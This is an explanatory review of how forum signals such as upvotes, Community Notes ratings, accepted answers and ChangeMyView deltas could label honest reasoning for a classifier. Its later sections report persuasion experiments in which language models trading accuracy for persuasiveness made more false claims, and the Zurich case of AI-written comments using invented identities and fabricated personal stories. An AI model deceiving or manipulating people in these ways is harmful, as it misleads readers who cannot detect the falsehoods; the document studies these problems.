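The measure of conformity, the odds that a vote agrees with the majority so far, doesn't isolate herding. A correct proof might get one upvote after another because each reader has checked it. Similarly, low conformity on a politics site may mean that its users are divided, even if each votes for their own side.

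If most voters on a forum share an opinion, they will upvote comments that express it, whatever the comments' rank or earlier score. A quality estimate adjusted only for position and herding will therefore count this support as quality.

### Giving opposing groups a say

Suppose a forum has 900 voters on one side of an issue and 100 on the other. Text A wins approval from 90 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller one. Text B wins approval from 65 per cent of each group.

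| Text | Approvals from the 900 | Approvals from the 100 | Total approvals | Average of the two groups' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 10 | 820 | 50% |
| B | 585 | 65 | 650 | 65% |

Raw votes favour A, but B wins if each side has equal weight.

Equal weighting would also fix the earlier example in which readers' labels ranked careless agreement above careful dissent. If readers on both sides favour their own side as much as in that example, average approval is 60 per cent for careful posts and 40 per cent for careless ones, whichever side wrote them.

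Forums rarely record which side a voter is on. A bridging algorithm infers this from patterns of agreement and rewards texts that people with different patterns approve of. The largest system of this kind is probably Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Its users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The platform shows a note publicly only if it has enough support from people who usually disagree.

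Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the system's original name, describe the basic model:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how generous ratings are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous one person is. The factors place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for viewpoint and generosity.

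For simplicity, suppose the overall mean and rater intercepts are zero, with the larger group at +1 and the smaller one at −1. Text A then has an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0.4, which gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the larger group and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller one. Text B has an intercept of 0.65 and a factor of 0. B has the higher intercept because the factor accounts for A's partisan support.

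This result depends on where the model puts zero on the scale. If the larger group were at +0.2 and the smaller one at −1.8, the same ratings would fit A with an intercept of 0.82, and A would beat B. Penalties on large values determine which solution the model reaches. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on intercepts five times as heavy as the penalty on factors, so that viewpoint explains as much of the ratings as possible before the intercepts do. This favours the original solution for A, but the penalty on rater factors favours the shifted one, because it keeps 900 people close to zero. A bridging score on a lopsided forum may therefore not give the two sides equal weight. Where the sides are known, an engineer can check this by calculating each side's approval separately.

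Under the basic rule, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be published. A note at −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful, and one in between needs more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds for the core model. X publishes its code and ratings, and *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7 per cent of the official decisions.

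### How well Community Notes works

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the algorithm by showing users potentially misleading posts with or without notes. In a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021, those who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the post. The figure was 22 per cent for notes that at least 84 per cent of raters had called helpful. The researchers had used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the comparison may overstate its advantage. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26 per cent.

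These surveys measured whether notes changed readers' beliefs, not whether the notes were accurate. A persuasive but mistaken note could also reduce agreement with a post.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings reward a habit of honest reasoning. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study in which notes that linked to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of a helpful rating. Notes that linked to strongly biased sources on either side got fewer helpful ratings. The finding is a correlation, so raters may have valued something else about the notes with links.

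Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.33 million notes with 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published only 10.85 per cent of the notes. The share was 27.2 per cent for notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4 per cent for elections, 6.7 per cent for immigration and 6.3 per cent for Israel and Gaza.

A classifier trained to recognise published notes could learn to favour certain topics. Words such as "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop" were typical of the published notes that divided raters least. Comparing notes on the same post would reduce this problem, but contested subjects would have few published notes to use.

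A shortage of raters also keeps notes unpublished. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published only 7.76 per cent of them. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68 per cent, close to the overall rate. So a missing label may be due more to a note's audience than to its text.

The core model also has only one scale of viewpoints. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second, the typical error in predicting ratings withheld from the model fell from 0.309 to 0.290. A third scale barely helped. They interpret the first scale as left versus right, and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

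They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. Of these, X had published 71.5 per cent of the notes that divided raters least on the second scale, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. This shows that people who agree about politics can still be divided about whom to trust, so a note on vaccines may have to satisfy both political opponents and people who trust different sources. The difference doesn't prove that the single scale was at fault, because the notes that divided raters most had low intercepts in both versions of the model, and some may simply have been less helpful.

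Coordinated raters are another threat. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small groups could influence which notes appeared. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defences, including detecting groups that rate together and waiting to collect more ratings. Its analysis covers only the core model, so it can't measure how easily a group could manipulate the live system.

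Some defences may penalise honest disagreement. The 2022 version excluded raters if fewer than 66 per cent of their early ratings matched the notes' provisional results. This threshold and a rule about the notes raters had written themselves together removed about half of all raters. The threshold would exclude careless or malicious people, but also careful people who often disagreed with the consensus. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 paper by Alimohammadi and colleagues, which argues that consensus-based systems push minority raters towards the majority view.

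### Bland texts and shared errors

Bridging rewards texts that few people on either side dislike, and a writer can produce one by saying very little. The polished and empty post about the town bridge might please both supporters and critics of the project, while a careful argument that the project was a mistake would probably divide them. The argument's ratings could resemble those of text A, with a large factor and a modest intercept.

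Tone also affects ratings, partly by design. Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes that were both informative and acceptable to a broad audience, and they recognised that readers may reject a well-sourced note because it seems combative. Agreeable wording is therefore a confounder when these ratings are used to train a classifier of honest reasoning.

One possible remedy is to compare texts with similar factors, such as several arguments for the same side. Those with higher intercepts won more approval than their viewpoint would predict, perhaps because they treated opponents fairly. No study here has tested whether expert readers would agree.

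Bridging also can't detect errors that both groups share. If 80 per cent of each side believes a false claim, a text repeating it could win 80 per cent approval from both, while a careful correction gets little from either. The insecure code on Stack Overflow may have gained votes this way, since programmers who otherwise disagree can all approve of code that removes an error message.

Bridging also requires a record of who cast each vote. X publishes this for Community Notes under anonymous identifiers, but Reddit and Stack Exchange generally don't, so an engineer outside those companies can't use bridging on most of the votes discussed so far.

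## Accepted answers

On Stack Exchange sites, the person who asked a question can place a green tick beside one answer. The tick records that person's judgement that the answer solved their problem, whereas an upvote total combines the opinions of many readers.

In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues report that askers accepted an answer to 59 per cent of questions on both technical and non-technical sites. On "meta" forums, where users discuss how a site is run, the figure was 37 per cent. The median accepted answer arrived within four and a half hours of the question. If a better answer appears a week later, the asker may already have stopped looking.

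About 42 per cent of questions had only one answer and 10 per cent had none. A tick on a lone answer shows that the asker found it good enough, but there is no other answer to compare it with.

### What the asker can check

A programmer who asks why a line of code produces an error can test an answer by running the suggested fix, and askers do seem to run such tests. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined comments reporting that an answer was out of date, and found that askers were more likely than other users to support the report with an error they had met while running the code. An answer that fixes the fault probably rests on a sound diagnosis more often than one that doesn't, although its author may have guessed the fix or remembered it from elsewhere.

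The test covers only what the asker was trying to do, so the insecure code that accepts every certificate would pass.

Advice is much harder to test. Someone who asks whether to leave a secure job for a start-up may wait years for the result, and will never know how the other choice would have turned out. The asker probably accepts the most convincing or comforting answer. Kim and Oh, cited by Burghardt and colleagues, studied the comments askers left on Yahoo! Answers and found that social and emotional criteria were among the main criteria for choosing a best answer, along with content and usefulness.

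On contested questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, askers may accept the answer they already believed. If most of a forum's users share an opinion, acceptances will have the same conformity bias as upvotes. Stack Exchange removes posts that are too subjective or argumentative, so it offers few labels on such questions.

### How askers choose

A tick is more informative if the asker compared the answers carefully. *The myopia of crowds* (2017), the journal version of the same study, looks for signs of this in data from 250 Stack Exchange communities between August 2009 and September 2014.

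For each vote or acceptance, the researchers recorded the features of the available answers just before the choice. These included each answer's place on the page, score, age, length, readability, number of links and author's reputation. They also calculated each answer's "word share", its share of all the words in the answers to that question. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature related to the chance that the user would pick the answer. They fitted separate models for askers, for people who voted before an answer was accepted and for those who voted after. They also separated questions by the number of answers available, from two to 20.

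Position on the page and word share were most strongly related to users' choices, and both relationships were stronger for askers than for voters. Once the model included word share, an answer's length in words had a slightly negative relationship with those choices, so answers seem to benefit from being longer than their rivals rather than from length itself. Links and the author's reputation mattered little. The weak effect of links is discouraging for a virtue classifier, since citing sources is one of the habits it should recognise.

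On most sites, the coefficients for page order and word share grew with the number of answers. The page order coefficient grew because Burghardt and colleagues divided each answer's position by the number of answers, so moving down one place counts as half the scale with two answers and a tenth with ten. Without this scaling, the coefficient would shrink. They defend the scaling because they wanted to compare the top of a list with the bottom, whatever its length. The growth in the word share coefficient is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because it remained when the model also included length in words, though it didn't appear on meta forums.

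The researchers then used the models to predict choices made in 2014, after the training data ended. When a page had many answers, the models gave a chosen answer a higher probability than an unchosen one about 90 per cent of the time. They predicted askers' choices better than those of people who voted before the asker accepted an answer. On technical sites with enough answers, the order of answers on the page predicted choices about as well as all the features together.

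Burghardt and colleagues take this as a sign that users, especially askers, rely on shortcuts instead of reading everything. They suggest that askers may be less able to recognise a good answer, because voting requires some reputation on the site and asking doesn't. Askers may also want a quick fix, while voters may look for answers that help other people. They conclude that upvotes may be a better standard of quality than askers' ticks.

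But askers may choose predictably even when they choose carefully. Page order reflects earlier votes, so the top answer may well be the best, and an asker who tested every answer would still often choose it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of shortcuts from that of answer quality. Votes and acceptance do seem to measure different things, since the correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance is only 0.1 to 0.2 in the 2016 version.

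The tick also affects later votes. Voters tended to favour the eventual accepted answer even before it had the tick, but they favoured it more strongly afterwards, and the increase was larger when there were more answers. This looks like voters following the asker's choice, although people who vote late may also differ from those who vote early. An engineer who wants to use both signals should count only the votes cast before the tick, because later ones partly reflect the asker's judgement.

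### Experiments with readers

Most people who use Stack Overflow only read it. In *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers*, Van der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2020) tested what draws such readers to an answer. They varied the amount of explanation, the score, the acceptance mark and the security of the code in an experiment with 1,188 participants. The amount of explanation affected which answer participants chose (p < 0.01), but the score and the acceptance mark had no statistically significant effect.

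Participants also explained their choices, and the researchers found that an answer's appearance could give readers false confidence, whether or not the code worked or was secure. A detailed explanation can be a sign of honest reasoning, but readers who find it convincing haven't necessarily checked the reasoning.

In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025), 91 people rated pieces of code on an imitation of Stack Overflow. They found code more helpful when it contained comments, which are notes that explain the code to human readers.

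| Evidence | Place on the page | Score | Acceptance mark | Amount of text or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices on Stack Exchange | Strongly related to choices | Weaker than place | More votes after the mark | Larger word share favoured |
| 1,188 readers | Not among the factors reported | No significant effect | No significant effect | Amount of explanation affected choices |
| 91 raters | No significant effect | No significant effect | Not among the factors reported | Comments in code favoured |

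The experiments and the observational study agree that the amount of text or explanation matters, but they seem to disagree about the site's own signals, scores and ticks. One possible reason is that these signals correlate with quality on the real site, which makes them look more influential than they are, while an experimenter can assign them independently of quality. People in an experiment may also read more carefully than someone with a deadline and 12 answers to look through. Choosing code to use is also a different task from deciding whether to vote. Neither result rules out small effects, and Burghardt's experiment with paid workers did find a preference for answers at the top of the list.

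These experiments suggest how an answer might gain approval without being tested, but they don't measure how often askers on the real site accept an answer that failed.

### Old answers and old ticks

An accepted answer can keep its tick after it becomes obsolete. Zhang and colleagues searched Stack Overflow data up to August 2017 for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated", and found 52,177 answers that users appeared to have called obsolete. They checked 669 by hand and found that about a quarter were false alarms, so they added more cases until they had 669 obsolete answers.

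In the full set, 44.1 per cent of the answers were accepted. For 58.4 per cent of the answers, the comment saying the answer was out of date appeared within 24 hours, so these answers were probably already out of date when posted. Answers most often became out of date because of changes to third-party libraries and programming languages.

Users updated only 20.5 per cent of the confirmed obsolete answers and added a new answer in 6.3 per cent of cases, after an average of 118 days. Askers can accept a better answer instead, but Zhang and colleagues found no case of this after a comment about obsolescence. Users edited 30.7 per cent of accepted answers after such a comment, compared with 24.8 per cent of other answers, though not every edit dealt with the problem.

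The 52,177 answers are about 0.2 per cent of the 23 million on the site at the time. The true share must be higher, because the search could find only answers that someone had complained about in those words. For instance, 10,793 answers referred to internet standards that newer versions had replaced, and their authors had updated only 611.

Outdated answers do less harm to a virtue classifier than to a classifier of correct code. A careful answer from 2012 is still an example of careful reasoning, even if its code no longer works on current software. Zhang and colleagues found that 63.8 per cent of the answers they confirmed as obsolete would still work for someone with older software. They advise answerers to state which version their answer applies to, a habit that a virtue classifier should reward. The tick gives answerers little reason to do so, because the asker awards it and usually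 knows which version she has.

### Speed, flattery and machine-written answers

Someone who wants their answer accepted, and the reputation points that come with that, has a reason to answer quickly. Burghardt and colleagues cite work by Anderson and others, which found that askers on Stack Overflow tended to favour the first answer. Early answers also tended to come from users with higher reputations, so speed may partly reflect expertise. In Burghardt and colleagues' own models, however, an answer's age and order of arrival had little effect. Even if askers don't care about speed, someone who spends a day checking sources may find that the asker has already accepted another answer.

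Because the asker alone chooses the accepted answer, acceptance may also reward agreeing with her. If she writes that she is leaning towards a certain database, an answer that recommends it may have the best chance of being accepted. An answer explaining that she has misunderstood the problem could help her more and still not be chosen. This is less likely on a testable question, where a flattering answer that doesn't work leaves her with the same error.

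Language models make it easy to produce agreeable, detailed answers quickly. Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike over its policy on AI-generated content, and the strike ended in August 2023, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). A machine-written fix that works deserves to be accepted as much as a human-written one, but if many such answers share a fluent, confident style, a classifier could learn to treat that style as a sign of sound reasoning. As with votes, using only text from before 2023 avoids most of the problem.

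### The shrinking supply of labels

Stack Overflow now produces very few new ticks. Users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, but only 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). If askers still accepted an answer 59 per cent of the time, the monthly number of ticks would have fallen from about 122,000 to about 570. These counts exclude deleted questions, so they fall as the site removes more. The July 2026 count, for example, fell from 1,442 to 1,175 between two queries.

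The number of questions on Stack Overflow was falling before chatbots became popular. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, the site received 109,120 questions, little more than half its peak. The decline then became much steeper, from 1.34 million questions in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025. PPC Land mentions both AI tools and the site's reputation for hostile moderation as causes.

The remaining questions also seem different. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders* describes a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, in which questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) includes a company statement that 64 per cent of respondents to the site's 2026 survey said they visited less often for simple questions, and that developers reported asking more advanced ones. Harder questions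 might attract more careful reasoning, but fewer people can answer them, so the asker may have no competing answers to compare.

The company has also launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents exchange and verify solutions. Training labels drawn from its records would show whether a solution worked for an agent. These labels may be useful for code, but they would not be human feedback.

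The archive still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Habits of reasoning change more slowly than software, so these older texts are still useful for training a virtue classifier, though less useful for testing it on recent writing.

### Pairs with a checkable result

Accepted answers are most defensible as labels when each is paired with another answer to the same question, and only where the asker could check the result. Even these pairs can mislead. Suppose a script fails whenever a date is missing. One answer says, "Replace line 4 with this." Another explains the cause, links to the manual and warns that its author has tested the fix only on version 3. Both work, but the asker tries the short one first and accepts it. A simple pairing rule would label the more careful answer as worse.

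An engineer could avoid many such errors by keeping a pair only if it meets these conditions:

- The question is about something testable, such as an error message or the output of a program.
- The other answer was already on the page when the asker chose.
- The asker left a comment saying that the other answer didn't work.
- The two answers are of similar length.
- No comment describes the accepted answer as outdated or unsafe.

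The condition about the asker's comment matters most, because when she reports that an answer failed, the engineer doesn't have to guess why she passed over it. Where the data allows, the engineer could also favour pairs in which the accepted answer was lower on the page, since the asker then chose it even though the other answer had the more favourable position.

These rules would discard most of the archive, but if only one question in 200 supplied a suitable pair, 24 million questions would yield 120,000. No study cited here has tested whether a classifier trained on such pairs would agree with expert judgements of honest reasoning. Nearly all the pairs would be about software. An author writing about software can show how she found a fault or admit what she hasn't tested, but she seldom has to treat an opposing view fairly.

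## Deltas awarded for changing someone's mind

Few accepted answers show how a writer handles disagreement, but disagreement is the purpose of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, where a user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a comment changes the user's mind, the user replies with a delta (the Greek letter Δ, a common symbol for change) and explains what changed.

The forum opened in January 2013 and had more than 3 million members by March 2023. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2023) describes its strict rules. The poster must really hold the opinion, be open to changing it, give reasons in at least 500 characters and be ready to discuss it within three hours. Anyone who replies directly has to question some part of the opinion, add something meaningful and avoid rudeness. A program called DeltaBot confirms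 each delta and ranks users by how many they have earned.

### Pairing winning and losing arguments

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. It used 18,363 discussions to develop its models and held out 2,263 later ones for a final test. It counted only deltas awarded by the person who wrote the opening post, although other readers can award them too. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection and counted 11,643 deltas among about a million comments.

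Tan and colleagues asked whether a model could identify which of two similar arguments in a discussion had won a delta. They paired each winner with the losing argument whose first reply had the most similar vocabulary. To measure similarity, they ignored very common words and divided the number of different words that appear in both replies by the number that appear in either. If one reply uses 60 different words, the other uses 50 and they share 22, the similarity is 22 ÷ 88, or 0.25.

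Each first reply had to contain at least 50 words, which removed most simple questions. The discussion also needed at least ten challengers. At least three losing arguments had to appear before the poster's last comment, so that the poster had probably seen some of them. These filters left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for the final test.

In one pair, the original poster says that people should be free to drive at any speed that isn't reckless. One challenger asks who would define "reckless" and how a court would decide fault in a crash. The other describes driving at 65 miles an hour and coming up behind a car doing 40, with barely time to react. Neither reply cites accident figures. The second, which is longer, won the delta.

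Winning arguments tended to be longer and calmer, with more links, examples and hedges such as "it could be the case". They also used more words that were not in the opening post. In a comparison of matched challengers by Dambanemuya and colleagues, successful challengers wrote 441 words on average and unsuccessful ones wrote 305. About 25 per cent of the successful challengers' words also appeared in the opening post, compared with 29 per cent for the unsuccessful ones.

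Tan and colleagues controlled for length by cutting the longer first reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Links and calm language still distinguished the winning replies, but hedges no longer clearly did. Hedges could still matter, since the cut may have removed many of them.

The table gives the approximate accuracy of two models, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Information used | First reply | All of the challenger's replies | First replies cut to equal length |
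|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 60 | 66 | 50 |
| Word overlap with the opening post | 65 | 71 | 64 |

A model that used the words of the first reply did no better than one that used only the word count. The most informative features compared the reply with the post it answered. An ordinary web page has no opening post, so a virtue classifier couldn't make this comparison.

### Predicting who will change their mind

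About 70 per cent of the busier discussions ended without a delta, so Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the opening post alone whether its author would award one. They used posts with at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the author, since a post that nobody seriously challenged would be little evidence of its author's openness.

Predicting whether an author could be persuaded was much harder than picking the winning argument. In a pilot study, people shown two posts did no better than chance at choosing the more persuadable author. The best model reached an AUC of 0.54. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

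Authors who changed their minds used "I" more often, "we" less often, and calmer language. Words such as "help" and "please" were typical of them, while "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" were typical of authors who didn't. Some of these signs fit with intellectual humility, but they are far too weak for scoring individual documents.

### Concession and storytelling

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used a language model to label replies from 3,051 discussions for ten kinds of persuasive strategy. They predicted whether the poster would award a delta by combining these labels with a language model's forecast of the same outcome.

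| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility, including by citing evidence | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

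A positive coefficient means a delta was more likely when the strategy was present. Each strategy's effect could also vary with the forecast in the model, so the size of a coefficient is hard to interpret by itself.

The result for concession is encouraging, because admitting that an opponent has a point is part of treating opposing views fairly. The result for evidence is less encouraging and seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that winners include more links. But the studies measured different things. Links are easy to count, whereas the language model's category for logic and evidence ranged from statistics to analogies. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that this category may include replies that mention evidence without using it well, and people checked few of the labels.

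To study storytelling, Nabhani and colleagues had seven students mark 620 posts and comments for whether they contained a story and for features such as suspense. They trained models on these ratings and applied the models to 963,253 comments. After accounting for length and for differences between users, an increase of one standard deviation in the story score raised the odds of a delta by 57 per cent. Such an increase would take a comment's chance of a delta from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

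The feature with the strongest effect was curiosity, which means describing part of a past event and leaving out details. A writer who withholds information to keep people reading isn't showing a habit of honest reasoning. Two earlier studies of the forum found little or no link between stories and persuasion, and Nabhani and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their use of a graded score. Their analysis also didn't match comments within discussions, so some of the effect may come from topics where both stories and deltas are more common.

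### Sound arguments, effective arguments and open-minded readers

A delta could mean that an argument was sound, that it was persuasive for some other reason, or that its reader was unusually willing to reconsider. The invented probabilities below show how these possibilities can be confused with one another.

| Argument | Chance of a delta from an open-minded poster | Chance of a delta from a stubborn poster |
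|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 2% |
| Unsound | 6% | 1% |
| Unsound, with a moving story | 12% | 3% |

If an engineer compares comments across the whole forum, an unsound argument to an open-minded poster (6 per cent) looks better than a sound one to a stubborn poster (2 per cent). Comparing arguments within the same discussion fixes this, because both have the same reader. But the unsound argument with the moving story still scores higher than the sound one in both columns, and no comparison based only on deltas can reveal that mistake.

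Sound arguments can also fail to change the poster's mind. Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, read a sample of the discussions and found that challengers often corrected minor points in the poster's reasoning, which usually had little effect even when the corrections were valid. Successful commenters more often found a gap in the reasoning and offered another way to see the issue without threatening the poster. In one discussion, the poster called DNA tests worthless. The winning commenter explained how genetic markers can change between generations and concluded that the tests have limits but aren't worthless.

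A careful correction of a small error is honest reasoning even when it earns no delta, so a classifier trained on deltas would learn from many such false negatives.

### The poster's explanation as a label

The explanation that comes with a delta might be more useful than the comment that earned it, because its writer has just said in public that they were wrong, or at least that they had missed something. In an example from *What Gets Echoed?* (2019), a poster writes, "I guess I never really looked at it as music serving different purposes." An engineer could use such explanations as positive examples of willingness to revise one's views, which the other signals hardly capture.

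*What Gets Echoed?* studies which words from the original post and the winning argument reappear in the explanation given for a delta. Its dataset could supply these explanations, but the paper doesn't examine whether they show an open mind. None of the delta studies described here tests deltas as labels for willingness to revise one's views.

Negative examples would be difficult to find. The same poster's replies to comments that didn't win a delta would keep the writer and topic constant, but they can't all be labeled negative, because refusing to change one's mind after a weak argument is also good reasoning. An engineer would need trained readers to pick out the replies in which the poster ignored or misrepresented a strong argument.

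The classifier could also learn to recognise the forum's stock phrases instead of honest revision. The forum requires an explanation with each delta, and many explanations presumably contain thanks and phrases such as "you changed my view". Removing the delta symbol and the most common phrases would help. A useful classifier would also have to recognise revision in very different texts, such as a blog post whose author corrects an earlier estimate and says why.

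The explanations might also show how much the poster's opinion changed. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that all earn the same delta: full reversals, modifications of a view, and concessions, in which the poster admits a good point without really changing position.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The main objection to using deltas is that persuasive text needn't be honest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and factual accuracy in experiments with language models. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models that were trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a subset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those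 of professional fact-checkers.

One method in these experiments closely resembles a classifier trained on deltas. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

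Accuracy fell more when the researchers told models to persuade by giving many facts. With this instruction, 62 per cent of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The instruction also made the model more persuasive.

False claims didn't seem more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become clearly more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. So inaccuracy may be a by-product of making as many claims as possible.

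Learning from persuasive text doesn't always make a model less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, though the models did not become clearly more persuasive.

Later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The models changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

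Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. These figures are rough because there were so few groups. Coached debaters made 54 per cent more claims than before but did not become clearly more persuasive. Participants were very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

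This is a serious problem for a virtue classifier because a text packed with specific claims looks like one that cites evidence. A classifier trained on deltas would probably score both highly, and it couldn't check the claims from the text alone.

### What good-faith rules may change

The participants in these experiments answered a survey in private. On r/ChangeMyView, posters ask for criticism, must explain publicly why they changed their minds, and can read replies from many people. If one challenger invents a statistic, another may point it out. A community with such rules might therefore reward honest arguments more than an ordinary audience does.

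Some evidence fits this idea. Comments that win deltas contain more links than other comments of the same length, and their language is calmer. Concession is associated with success and changing the subject with failure. Tan and colleagues also found that a line of argument with several challengers was less likely to win a delta than one of the same length with a single challenger. They suggest that the challengers may sometimes have disagreed with each other, which would be a sign that open criticism makes persuasion harder. Another possible explanation is that weak opening arguments attract more challengers.

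All of this evidence concerns style and behaviour. None of these studies checked whether winning comments were more accurate than losing ones, or compared the forum with a similar one without its rules. A link may lead to a poor source, and a challenger can concede a small point as a tactic. The forum's rules also require every direct reply to challenge the poster, so a challenger who notices an error on her own side has little reason to mention it.

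A researcher could test the idea by fact-checking the matched pairs of arguments that Tan and colleagues compiled. If winning arguments were no more accurate than losing ones, the case for using deltas as a label for honest reasoning would be much weaker.

### Topic, order and small shifts

Some topics produce far more deltas than others. Jo and colleagues sorted the discussions into 20 topics and found that posters changed their minds most often about food, computers and games, clothing, art, education and everyday life. In Tan and colleagues' analysis, government was among the subjects on which posters were least likely to change their minds. Pairing arguments within a discussion doesn't fully correct for this, because a discussion without a delta has no winning argument to pair. The training data will therefore contain relatively few arguments about politics and many about subjects on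 which people have little to lose by changing their minds.

Models trained on topics where deltas are common may still work on topics where deltas are rarer. Jo and colleagues trained models on the seven topics with the highest rates of deltas and tested them on the other 13. A simple model based on words and short phrases had an AUC of 0.709 on new discussions of the training topics and 0.696 on the other topics. For a more complex model that compared each comment with the opening post, the AUC fell from 0.720 to 0.694.

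Early challengers also have an advantage. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Tan and colleagues found that early entry also helped people who were new to the forum, so the advantage isn't just due to experienced users arriving first. A later challenger may be repeating a point, or the poster may have stopped reading. The advantage was small within the matched pairs, where order alone predicted the winner only 54 per cent of the time.

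An engineer could avoid treating unread comments as failures by using only comments that the poster answered. Jo and colleagues did this, and 1,890 of the 42,710 comments in their training set counted as successful.

Even then, the delta may be on the wrong comment. A poster might read one argument and remain unconvinced, change their mind while talking to someone else, and then return to give the first person a delta. Jo and colleagues tried to correct for this by reconstructing the order in which the poster read the comments and crediting the last one read before the delta.

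Many smaller changes of mind earn no delta. A poster who goes from 95 per cent sure to 75 per cent has responded to the argument, but may not think that their view has changed. A classifier trained on deltas would treat the comment that caused this shift as a failure.

Deltas also record an immediate reaction, and persuasion can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. People who volunteer for criticism and explain their change of mind may keep their new view longer, but the delta doesn't show whether they do.

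### Gaming and the Zurich experiment

DeltaBot's ranking gives users a reason to collect deltas. The simplest way to collect them is to answer posts on easy topics and avoid stubborn posters. A dishonest user could also post an opinion they don't hold and award a delta to their own second account. The rules forbid insincere posts, but moderators can't see what a poster believes. The studies here don't estimate how often this happens.

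Winning a delta also brings attention. Dambanemuya and colleagues compared successful challengers with similar unsuccessful ones before and after the award, and estimated that a delta led to roughly two extra replies. Most of the increase remained when they left out replies to the winning comment. An engineer who combines deltas with upvotes should therefore use only the votes from before the delta, as with accepted answers.

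Language models add a more serious problem. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there to test how persuasive the comments were. Some used invented identities and personal experiences. Users who argued with these accounts hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment and didn't know they were talking to a machine.

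The deltas such comments receive may be sincere. A reader who changes her mind after reading a stranger's story cannot tell that it was invented, and a classifier that sees only the text cannot detect this either. If personal stories help win deltas, as Nabhani and colleagues report, fabricating them is an obvious strategy for anyone who wants to persuade. People could always do this, but a language model can invent a suitable biography for every discussion.

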